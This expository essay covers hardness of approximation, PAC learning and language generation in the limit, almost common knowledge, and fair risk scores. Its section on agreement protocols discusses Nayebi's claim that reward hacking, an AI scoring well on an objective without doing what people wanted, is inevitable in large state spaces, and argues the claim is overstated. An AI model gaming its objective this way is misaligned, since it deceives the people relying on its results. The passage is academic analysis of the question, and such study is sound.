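A unique game is like label cover, except that each link matches the labels at its two ends one to one. A labelling that satisfies every link is easy to find if one exists, because choosing one point's label determines its neighbours' labels, and so on. The unique games conjecture is that, for every δ above zero and a large enough number of labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − δ of the links from games in which no labelling satisfies a fraction δ.

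The link with Max-Cut is again a test for dictators. The checker reads a table at two strings that differ in each place with probability 0.845, and accepts if the two bits it reads differ. A dictator passes with probability 0.845 and majority with probability about 0.742. The theorem of Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz that also applies to circular group rankings implies that no function passes noticeably more often than majority if every voter has little influence. The ratio of majority's probability to the dictator's is again 0.878, so if the conjecture is true, this is the exact threshold for Max-Cut.

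Many researchers doubted the conjecture, partly because unique games have an algorithm that is much faster than exponential, though slower than polynomial. In 2018, building on work with Irit Dinur and Guy Kindler, Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof of a related statement, the 2-to-2 theorem. In a 2-to-2 game, each link matches pairs of labels, so a label at one end allows two at the other. The theorem states that the gap between 1 − δ and δ is NP-hard for these games.

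Each 2-to-2 link can be replaced by two one-to-one links, and any labelling that satisfies the 2-to-2 link then satisfies exactly one of the two. It is therefore NP-hard to distinguish unique games in which some labelling satisfies almost half the links from those in which no labelling satisfies a share δ of them. The Unique Games Conjecture requires almost all the links instead of almost half, so *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes the result as halfway to a proof. The article quotes Boaz Barak, previously a prominent doubter, who calls the result "very strong evidence" for the conjecture.

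In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, including a claimed full proof of the conjecture. Xie (2026) reports in *What the Machine Invented* that the proof adds a new gadget to a theorem from earlier work by Khot, Minzer and Safra. OpenAI also released a version for the proof-checking system Lean, but Xie did not run it, and the manuscript had not yet been peer reviewed. If the proof is correct, the threshold of 0.878 depends only on P ≠ NP.

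### Shorter proofs

The length of a PCP affects how much time we can prove an approximation algorithm must take. Suppose solving a formula of size $n$ takes $2^n$ steps, and creating the gap turns it into a formula of size $n^{10}$, as ten-fold parallel repetition could. If the new formula has size 10 billion, the original has size 10, so we can conclude only that approximation takes about 1,000 steps.

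Dinur's method increases the size only by a factor of a power of $\log n$, but in the "no" case it can't lower the share of satisfiable constraints below 1/2. Bafna, Minzer and Vyas (2024), in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, make this share as small as desired with a similar increase in size. They first place the constraints on a high-dimensional expander, a network with many overlapping, well-connected clusters. Messages can travel across it reliably even if a small share of the links are corrupted. The checker then reads the labels of whole groups of points and tests whether overlapping groups agree. Using all possible groups would make the proof far too long, but the expander provides a much smaller collection that works nearly as well. A final step reduces the number of labels to a constant.

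A 2025 paper on error-correcting codes, *3-Query RLDCs are Strictly Stronger than 3-Query LDCs*, extends the construction so that a checker can also recover parts of the original proof.

Bafna and colleagues deduce that guaranteeing more than 7/8 + ε for Max-3SAT takes at least $2^{n/(\log n)^C}$ steps, where $C$ depends on ε. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is that 3SAT itself takes exponential time. In late October 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed to have disproved this hypothesis. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams, a long-standing sceptic. If the claims are correct, this proof of the time bound fails. The PCP construction and Håstad's NP-hardness theorem do not rely on the hypothesis,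 so they would be unaffected.

### Better gadgets

Researchers often transfer a gap from one problem to another with a gadget, a small set of constraints that replaces each constraint of the original problem. A standard gadget replaces the clause "x or y or z" with ten clauses of at most two variables, using an extra variable $w$:

- x; y; z; w
- not x or not y; not y or not z; not z or not x
- x or not w; y or not w; z or not w

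If the original clause is true, the best choice of $w$ satisfies exactly seven of the ten clauses. If it is false, at most six can be satisfied. (Nagda and colleagues also use this example, but misprint the last three clauses.) Applying this construction to Håstad's gap gives formulas in which either 70% of the clauses can be satisfied or at most about 68.75% can, so approximating the two-variable problem to a ratio better than 55/56 is NP-hard. Deciding whether all the clauses can be satisfied, however, takes polynomial time when each clause has two variables.

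Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for gadgets for Max-k-Cut, the version of Max-Cut with $k$ groups. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps those that score well. Scoring a gadget means checking every way to divide its points among the groups. Their largest gadget, with 19 points and four groups, has about 275 billion, so they also used AlphaEvolve to make the scoring program about 10,000 times faster. Because a faster program might give wrong scores, they checked the final gadgets by brute force.

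| Problem | Best algorithm | Earlier NP-hardness | With AlphaEvolve's gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-3-Cut | 0.836 | 0.941 | 0.965 |
| Max-4-Cut | 0.857 | 0.9883 | 0.987 |
| Metric TSP | just under 1.5 | 117/116 | 111/110 |

The Max-4-Cut and metric TSP results improved on the best known limits. For Max-3-Cut, the new gadget improved on earlier gadgets, but not on the limit of 16/17 that other researchers had obtained from a PCP designed for that problem. In November 2026, *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut and for Max-k-Cut with Small k* reported further improvements and credited the main ideas to Anthropic's language model Claude.

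These improvements are small compared with the remaining uncertainty. For metric TSP, it is NP-hard to guarantee a tour within 0.9% of the shortest, while the best known algorithm guarantees a tour within only about 50%. Nobody knows where the threshold lies between these figures.

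## Learning that is probably approximately correct: weakening the problem of induction

Someone planning a delivery route has all the information she needs and lacks only time, but in other problems some of the information is missing. Bread has nourished people so far, so we expect the next loaf to do the same, but no observation of past loaves rules out that it will be poisonous. Inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones are called inductive, and in 1739 the philosopher David Hume argued that no reasoning can support them.

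### Hume's argument

In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma. The inference about bread seems to need the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure logic can't establish this assumption, because we can imagine without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Experience can't establish it either, because past uniformity is evidence of future uniformity only if we already assume that the future resembles the past. Hume didn't deny that people make such inferences, but he thought they came from habit rather than reason.

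Henderson also describes replies that weaken the conclusion. Even if logic can't prove that the next loaf will nourish us, it might prove that the loaf very probably will.

### No free lunch

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which someone predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and never in the remaining one. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is therefore right half the time, including the method of always predicting the opposite of what happened the day before.

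In a stronger version, a learner gets $m$ examples, each labelled yes or no by an unknown rule, and outputs its own rule for labelling new cases. The error of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a new case. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove in *Understanding Machine Learning* that if there are at least $2m$ possible cases, then for every learner there is a situation in which some rule has zero error, but the learner's rule has error at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

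To see why, take $2m$ equally likely cases and label each one by tossing a coin. The examples cover at most half of the cases. The learner is wrong on each of the others with probability 1/2, because the labels it has seen are independent of the ones it hasn't. Its average error over all labellings is therefore at least 1/4, so its average error is at least 1/4 for some labelling. If its error on that labelling were below 1/8 more than 6/7 of the time, the average would be below $\frac17 + \frac67 \cdot \frac18 = \frac14$, even if it got everything wrong the rest of the time. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises the theorem so that a computer can check the proof.

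The learner's worst-case average error grows with the number of possible cases. With $100m$ cases, it is at least 49.5%, which is hardly better than guessing.

### Valiant's definition

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning that is now called probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning. Suppose someone on an island wants to predict from a papaya's softness and colour whether it will be tasty. The definition makes four concessions:

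- The learned rule may mislabel a share ε of new cases, since a finite number of papayas may not include every rare kind.
- The learner may do worse than this with probability δ, since the examples may be unrepresentative. Even if 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, the first few could all be bad.
- The learner needs to succeed only if the perfect rule belongs to a set $H$ of candidate rules, which it knows before seeing the examples. For instance, $H$ could contain every rule that calls a papaya tasty when its softness and colour both fall within certain ranges.
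- New cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples, and all are independent. The learner doesn't need to know the distribution.

The set of rules $H$ is PAC learnable if, for all positive ε and δ, there is a number of examples from which a learner can find a rule with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same learner and number of examples must work for every distribution and whichever rule in $H$ is perfect.

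If $H$ is finite, the learner can pick any rule in $H$ that fits all the examples. A rule with an error above ε fits one random example with probability less than $1 - \varepsilon$, so it fits all $m$ with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such rules, where $|H|$ is the number of rules in $H$. The probability that any of them fits all the examples is therefore at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is no more than δ if

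$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $2^{20}$ rules (about a million), an error of 5% and a failure probability of 1%, 370 examples are enough. Reducing the failure probability to one in a million raises the number only to 554. Even with $2^{1000}$ rules, about 14,000 examples are enough, because the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of rules.

If no rule in $H$ is perfect, the learner can pick the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. If $H$ contains $2^{20}$ rules, about 15,300 examples are enough to be 99% sure that the chosen rule's error rate is within 5 percentage points of the best rule's.

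### Which concession matters

Allowing some error and some chance of failure doesn't avoid the no-free-lunch theorem, which assumes that a perfect rule exists and that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. If there are infinitely many possible cases and $H$ contains every rule, no learner can guarantee an error below 1/8 with probability above 6/7, however many examples it sees. Nor can any learner guarantee an error of at most 40% with probability above 5/6, even though tossing a coin gives an error of 50%. So when ε measures the error rate, the limit holds even for large tolerances, and restricting $H$ is what removes it.

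The restricted class $H$ can still be infinite. Suppose papayas are tasty exactly when their softness is below some threshold. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, but 106 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with a failure probability of at most 1%. The learner is likely to see examples close to the true threshold on both sides, so any threshold that fits them will misclassify few papayas.

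In 1970 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found the property that matters, now called the VC dimension. A set of rules shatters a set of cases if its rules can label those cases in every possible way. The VC dimension of $H$ is the size of the largest set of cases that $H$ shatters. Threshold rules have dimension 1. If papayas softer than the threshold count as tasty, for example, no threshold can label the firmer of two papayas tasty and the softer one not tasty. Rules that call a papaya tasty when its softness and colour each fall within a certain range correspond to rectangles, and have dimension 4. Given any five points, a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest also contains the fifth, so no rule can exclude only that point.

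For yes-or-no labels, $H$ is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, $H$ shatters some set of $2m$ cases for every $m$, and the coin-tossing argument applies to that set. If the dimension is a finite number $d$, the number of ways $H$ can label $m$ cases grows at most like $m^d$ instead of $2^m$, so an infinite set of rules behaves much like a finite one. For example, rectangles can label 100 points in at most about 4.1 million of the $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible ways.

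The no-free-lunch limit therefore becomes a trade-off. A larger $H$ is more likely to contain an accurate rule, but the learner needs more examples to find it.

### Learning without a deadline

Another way to weaken the requirement is to let the number of examples depend on the situation. If the possible cases can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a learner that memorises its examples and gives a default answer for any case it hasn't seen will have an error that approaches zero as it sees more examples, for every distribution and every perfect rule. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that any number of examples fixed in advance is too few in some situation.

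However, nobody can tell in advance how many examples the memoriser will need. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also point out that success in the limit is easy to add to other learners. A learner can start with any method that gives a bound on its own error, and switch to memorising whenever the bound is too high. They conclude that success in the limit is a very weak requirement. Logical inductors have a similar weakness, since there is no computable bound on how long their prices take to converge.

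A compromise is to let $H$ contain every rule that a computer program can express, but to favour short programs. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true error of every rule exceeds its error on the examples by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the program in bits. For 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, this is 7 percentage points for a 1,000-bit program and 22 for a 10,000-bit one.

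This bound gives some support to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and any rule is short in some language. The bound holds for every such language, as long as the choice of language doesn't depend on the examples. The guarantee therefore comes from fixing preferences among rules in advance rather than from simplicity as such.

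### What do the guarantees justify?

David Wolpert, who proved some of the first no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent". Cross-validation, a common way to choose between learning methods, tests each method on examples held back from training and picks the one that does best. In Wolpert's view, this is no better justified than picking the one that does worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) similarly argues that if two scientists choose differently from the same set of methods, we have no a priori basis for preferring one's hypothesis over the other's.

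Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the methods perform equally well only because the theorems give every possible situation the same weight. Under that weighting, the labels of unseen cases behave like independent coin tosses, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In their view, the theorems still show that no method succeeds in every situation, so any procedure that draws a conclusion from data alone must have some built-in bias.

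But many standard methods take a set of candidate rules as a second input. We can then ask whether a method does as well as possible for any set it is given. Choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples passes this test, while choosing the rule that makes the most does not. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that such methods are justified relative to the chosen set.

This is a good defence of the methods, but it doesn't fully answer Hume. The bound of 370 examples is a mathematical theorem, so it offers a purely logical argument for a probable conclusion, but it assumes that $H$ contains an accurate rule and that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. If a bakery changes its flour supplier, a guarantee based on earlier loaves no longer applies, and evidence that the bakery won't change suppliers is itself inductive. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that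 each application needs its own assumptions. They side with philosophers who reject Hume's demand for a general principle that nature is uniform and instead look for justification case by case. This won't satisfy someone who thinks that those assumptions must eventually rest on such a principle.

### Learnable in principle

Even when a few thousand examples contain enough information, finding a good rule may take too long, for instance if it requires trying $2^{1000}$ rules one by one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a case where enlarging $H$ helps. Suppose each rule consists of three lists of conditions on $n$ yes-or-no features, and outputs yes if all the conditions on at least one list hold. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm that must output a rule of the same form can learn these rules.

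But any rule of this kind can be rewritten as a single list of requirements, each of which is met when at least one of three conditions holds. There are only $(2n)^3$ possible requirements, so the learner can start with all of them and delete any that a yes-example violates. Learning with this larger set of rules takes on the order of $n^3$ examples instead of $n$, but the computation becomes easy. Some learnable sets of rules allow no such trick if, as cryptographers assume, some one-way functions become easy to invert with a secret key.

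For some other learning tasks, it may be impossible to settle whether learning is possible. In 2019 Shai Ben-David and four co-authors considered a learner that sees random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn from an unknown distribution over finitely many values, and must find a finite set that contains nearly all of the probability. They proved that the learnability of this task can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory, because it depends on how many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the real numbers. This result doesn't affect the VC theorem, which is about yes-or-no labels.

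### Identifying a language

PAC learning relies on random examples. In 1967 Mark Gold studied what happens when an adversary chooses them. The adversary picks a language (a set of strings) from a known list. It then reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. The learner never sees examples of strings outside the language. After each string, the learner guesses which language the adversary picked. It identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

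Gold proved that this is impossible even for some simple lists of languages. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a proof that uses sets of integers in place of languages. In a simplified version, the list contains the set of all integers and, for each $n = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, the set of all integers from $-n$ upwards.

The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, … until the learner guesses "0 and up". The learner must eventually make this guess, or it would fail if that were the right answer. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and up", then reveals −2, and so on. This process reveals every integer, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner guesses wrong infinitely many times.

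### Generating instead of identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan only require the learner to produce a new string from the language after each string it sees. It succeeds if all its outputs are valid from some point on. In the example with integers, it can name a number larger than any it has seen. They prove that a single algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages (a list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), as long as it can check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list.

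Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner chooses its strings from what they call critical languages. A language is critical if it fits the strings so far and is contained in every earlier language on the list that also fits. At step $t$, the learner considers the first $t$ languages, takes the last critical one, and outputs a new string from it. Simply using the first language that fits would fail if a language containing the true one came earlier on the list, because no valid string would ever rule it out.

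Suppose the $n$th language is the set of positive multiples of $n$, and the adversary has revealed 4, 8 and 12. The last critical language among the first three is the multiples of 2, so the learner might output 2, which is a mistake if the true language is the multiples of 4. After the adversary reveals 16, the learner also considers the fourth language. That language is critical, so the learner outputs a multiple of 4 such as 20, which is valid whether the true language is the multiples of 4 or the multiples of 2.

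The same thing happens in general. Any earlier language that doesn't contain the true one lacks some string that the adversary will eventually reveal. Once the adversary has revealed such a string for each of these languages, the true language is critical and stays critical. Every later critical language is contained in it, so the learner's outputs are valid from then on, even though the learner may never determine which language is the true one. Changing the goal therefore avoids the impossibility in Gold's theorem.

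### The limit returns when outputs must be broad

The learner may end up using only a small part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with mode collapse, in which a generative AI model produces only a narrow range of outputs. They compare the learner's early mistakes with a kind of hallucination, since the mistaken strings belong to a language consistent with the data but not to the true one. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) reports that they left open whether a learner must give up breadth to achieve validity.

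Gold's argument shows that avoiding hallucination conflicts with breadth if breadth means covering everything. Suppose that, from some point on, the strings the learner can output and those it has seen must together make up the whole language. In the example with integers, the adversary can wait until the learner covers exactly "0 and up", then reveal −1, and so on. The learner then fails infinitely many times to cover the full set of integers. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), by Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas, studies this conflict between hallucination and mode collapse. According to *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024), this line of work resolved the open question for a large family of language models.

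Partial breadth is easier to achieve. In 2025 Kleinberg and Fan Wei showed that for every countable list of languages, a learner can avoid mistakes in the limit and still output a positive share of the true language, measured along a fixed ordering of all strings. However, *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) proves strong impossibility results for learners that must achieve breadth in time without hallucinating. It concludes that breadth is possible if some hallucination is allowed, and that a learner can minimise hallucination but not eliminate it.

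*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) classifies collections of languages by how much a learner must hallucinate. For each combination of a hallucination rate and a level of breadth, it finds a collection for which a learner can achieve that combination but nothing stricter. Collections that require hallucination even without a demand for breadth must be uncountable, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm handles every countable one. The paper also finds collections for which more hallucination doesn't allow more breadth. Whether more hallucination ever allows more breadth without a time limit is an open question.

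These theorems don't predict how often a chatbot will make false statements. They assume that every training string is valid, let an adversary choose their order, and ignore how common different strings are. A false statement counts as a hallucination in these theorems only if the "language" is the set of true statements rather than grammatical ones.

*PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) brings back random examples and the tolerance ε. It points out that either goal is trivial by itself, since a generator that can output any string has full breadth and one that repeats its training examples never hallucinates. For generators that meet a balance condition, approximately achieving both goals is at least as hard as approximately learning the whole distribution of strings.

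## Almost common knowledge and approximate agreement

Unlike the learners in the last section, who only had to find out about the world, people who act together must also work out what the others know. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Messages that might get lost can't create common knowledge, and some kinds of cooperation are impossible without it.

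### Two generals

Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses their army. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. If the first general sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, he doesn't know whether it arrived. The second can send a confirmation, but then she doesn't know whether that arrived.

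No plan can lead to an attack while guaranteeing that neither general attacks alone. Suppose there were such a plan, and take the case where the generals attack after the fewest delivered messages. At least one message must have been delivered, because the generals have no plan to attack without any. The sender of the last delivered message would have attacked even if the enemy had captured that messenger and all later ones, because he would have seen the same things. The other general would then have to attack too, so one fewer message would have been enough, which is a contradiction.

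*Common knowledge revisited* credits the coordinated attack problem to Gray in 1978. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, explained it by proving that whenever generals following a correct plan attack, the attack is common knowledge. They also proved that if messages can get lost, sending them can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without them.

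The problem becomes easy if the generals accept a small risk. The first general can send three messengers and then attack regardless. If each messenger has a 1% chance of capture, he attacks alone only one time in a million. But this works only if both generals are willing to follow the plan when the time comes.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, studied players who do what is best for them given what they know. In a version of the game that fits the generals, the enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the enemy is strong, attacking costs a general 10 whatever the other does. If the enemy is weak, the payoffs to the first and second general are as follows:

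| | Second attacks | Second holds |
|---|---|---|
| First attacks | 5, 5 | −10, 0 |
| First holds | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |

Even against a weak enemy, a general should attack only if the other has at least a 2/3 chance of attacking.

Only the first general learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, his computer sends a message to the second general's computer, which automatically confirms it. The first general's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each general then sees how many messages their own computer sent. When the enemy is weak, at least ten messages arrive about 90% of the time.

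Neither general ever attacks, however many messages arrive:

1. If the first general's computer sent nothing, the enemy is strong, so he holds.
2. If the second general's computer received nothing, either the enemy is strong (probability 50%) or the enemy is weak and the first message got lost (0.5%). The enemy is therefore almost certainly strong, so she holds.
3. If the first general's computer sent one message and got no reply, either the message got lost (1%) or the reply did (0.99%). There is a 50.25% chance that it was the message, in which case she holds by step 2. She attacks with probability at most 49.75%, which is below 2/3, so he holds.
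4. If the second general's computer sent one message and got no reply, there is likewise a 50.25% chance that her message got lost. The first general is then in the position described in step 3 and holds, so she does too.

The same reasoning applies to any larger number of messages. After 100 confirmations, each general still thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other has seen one fewer message and will hold.

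A more reliable network doesn't help, because if messages get lost with probability ε, the chance in steps 3 and 4 is $1/(2-\varepsilon)$, which is always above one half. Raising the reward for a joint attack can help. If it were 15 instead of 5, a general would need to be only 40% confident that the other will attack, and step 3 would fail. The induction also assumes that both generals reason through every step, which real people may not do. *Faulty Communication* shows that the result still holds with more realistic timing of messages and in some cases with more than two players.

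### Common belief to a high degree

After 100 confirmations, the generals are certain at about 100 levels of "he knows that she knows" and no further. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) weakens common knowledge differently, keeping all the levels but requiring less certainty at each. Someone p-believes a fact if they give it probability at least p. A fact is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on.

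Suppose we turn off the automatic confirmations, so that the first general's computer sends only one message. If the message arrives, the second general is certain that the enemy is weak, and the first is 99% sure that it arrived. It is then common 99%-belief that the enemy is weak. We can confirm this without checking infinitely many levels of belief by finding an event that everyone 99%-believes whenever it happens and that also makes everyone 99%-believe the enemy is weak. The message's arrival is such an event.

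Now both generals can attack, even though the first doesn't know that the second knows the enemy is weak. The first expects to gain 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 10 = 4.85, and the second gains 5. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) gets a similar result with a mediator who informs both players in the same way, provided messages rarely get lost.

The same idea works for other games. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, and it is common p-belief that the players are in a game with a certain equilibrium. Suppose also that everyone who holds this belief plays her part in that equilibrium. Each of them assigns probability at least p to being in that game, and at least p to the others playing their parts. She therefore assigns probability at least $1 - 2(1-p)$ to both being true, in which case she can't gain by deviating. Her expected gain from deviating is thus at most $2(1-p)$,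 or 0.02 when p is 99%. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) credits Monderer and Samet with the first general results of this kind.

Two reasonable meanings of "almost common knowledge" therefore give opposite results. Certainty at 100 levels doesn't allow the generals to attack, but 99% confidence at every level does. Morris shows that with messages like those in the e-mail game, the fact in question is never common p-belief for any p of at least 1/2. He also notes that extra information can reduce common p-belief, as the automatic confirmations do here.

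The result also depends on when we measure the gain from abandoning a plan. Suppose confirmations are restored, but the generals plan to ignore them and attack whenever they know that the enemy is weak. If the first general gets no reply, he loses 2.54 on average by attacking, so he would rather hold. But when the enemy is weak, he gets no reply only 1.99% of the time. Averaged over all the ways the exchange could go, he would gain about 0.05 by abandoning the plan when no reply comes. The plan is therefore a near-equilibrium before the messages go out, though not after every possible exchange.

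Similar definitions of almost common knowledge can differ greatly. Morris compares common p-belief with iterated p-belief, in which the first player p-believes the fact, p-believes that the second p-believes it, p-believes that the second p-believes that the first p-believes it, and so on, and likewise for the second player. The two definitions are equivalent when p is 1, but common p-belief is more demanding when p is lower because each level requires believing several things jointly, and someone who is 99% sure of each of two things may be only 98% sure of both. Morris constructs a fact that is iterated 99.9%-belief at least 99.9% of the time but never common 50.1%-belief, though his construction needs about $5 \times 10^{13213}$ possible situations.

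### Agreeing to disagree

Common knowledge also rules out some disagreements. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who estimate the chance of rain. They have a common prior, meaning they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if their current estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, even if Alice and Bob have seen different evidence.

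To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's estimate is $a$ and Bob's is $b$. Let $F$ be the set of situations that their common knowledge leaves open. Whatever Alice might have observed in $F$, her estimate would be $a$, so the probability of rain given $F$ is $a$. The same argument for Bob shows that this probability is $b$, so $a = b$.

This limit is robust if we replace common knowledge with common p-belief. Morris credits Zvika Neeman with showing that the estimates can then differ by at most $1 - p$, or one percentage point when p is 99%. Morris shows that they can differ by at most $2(1-p)$ even when the estimates would be common p-belief only if Alice and Bob ignored some of their information. So extra messages that prevent coordination needn't allow more disagreement.

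Aumann's theorem doesn't explain how people reach agreement. According to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that two people with a common prior can agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after exchanging on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ messages. They take turns announcing their current estimates.

A short argument gives this bound. Suppose Alice announces $a$, and Bob's estimate after hearing it is $b$. Among all the cases where Alice would announce 0.7, it rains 70% of the time, so Bob's new estimates in those cases average 0.7. The same holds for any other value of $a$, so

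$$\mathbf{E}[b^2] = \mathbf{E}[a^2] + \mathbf{E}[(b-a)^2].$$

As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability above δ, each announcement raises the average squared estimate by more than $\varepsilon^2\delta$. That average can't exceed 1, so there are fewer than $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ such announcements. For ε = δ = 0.1, 1,000 messages are enough for Alice and Bob's estimates to be within 0.1 of each other with probability at least 0.9, however much they know.

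Two people can agree without being well informed, though. Suppose each of them secretly tosses a fair coin, and they want to know whether the results match. Both estimate the probability of a match at 1/2, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other's estimates, even though revealing their coins would give them the answer.

A similar problem arises when people have to choose an action. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who exchange opinions about which action is best until they agree. It shows that reaching agreement this way can take arbitrarily many bits even when a better protocol needs few. The quality of the action they agree on can also fall exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

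### Many agents and many objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) uses approximate agreement as a model of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. The model has $N$ agents, some human and some AI, and $M$ objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each objective scores each of $D$ possible situations from 0 to 1. The agents exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. The agents don't need a common prior, but they must have common knowledge of which situations each agent could tell apart.

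Nayebi proves that ideal reasoners can always reach such agreement, using at most on the order of $MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ messages. He also proves a lower bound. For some objectives and priors, every protocol needs at least on the order of

$$MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. He concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable", and recommends choosing a small set of objectives.

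The lower bound is too small to support this conclusion by itself. For two agents, 1,000 objectives and ε = 1%, the formula gives about 27,000 bits, or three kilobytes, ignoring the constant factor. The required communication becomes prohibitive only with an enormous number of objectives or agents, for instance if every possible situation has its own objective. A language model's training text is also far larger than three kilobytes, although it may not determine what people want.

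The factor $N^2$ is doubtful too. In the first version of the paper, Nayebi (2025) proves the bound for agents who already share a prior, and gets $N^2$ by adding up the communication each pair needs to agree. But one message can help many pairs. Suppose each agent has a private number, and the score is the average of these numbers. Everyone can send their number to one agent, who then sends everyone the average. This takes about $2N$ messages, not $N^2$.

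A stronger lower bound replaces $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with $D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\nu$ measures how far apart the agents' priors are. This can be a serious obstacle, because $D$ doubles with every yes-or-no feature of a situation. However, the bound applies only if each bit of a message carries limited evidence and the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way. The factor $D$ seems to come from reconciling the probabilities of all the situations, whereas the agents only need to agree on $M$ averages.

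Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power, who learn about each other's priors by drawing random samples. If two priors differ only in a situation with probability ν, finding the difference takes about 1/ν samples, which is exponential in $D$ when ν is as small as $e^{-D}$. He concludes from this that reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on an objective without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces.

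But such a rare situation barely changes the average of a score between 0 and 1, so overlooking it needn't prevent approximate agreement. The argument shows that random sampling is a poor way to find rare dangers, which supports Nayebi's advice to directly test the situations that matter most for safety. It doesn't show that approximate agreement about average scores is exponentially hard.

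## Risk scores that are nearly fair to two groups

American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores meant the same for both groups, because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Both claims were roughly correct, and several researchers soon proved that almost no score could have satisfied both sides.

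### Three conditions that conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores from 0 to 1 that estimate the probability of some outcome, such as a new arrest. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
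- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two base rates are equal. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions.

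To see why there are no other exceptions, let $p$ be a group's base rate, and let $y$ and $x$ be the average scores of its members with and without the outcome. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to $p$, so $py + (1-p)x = p$, or

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y).$$

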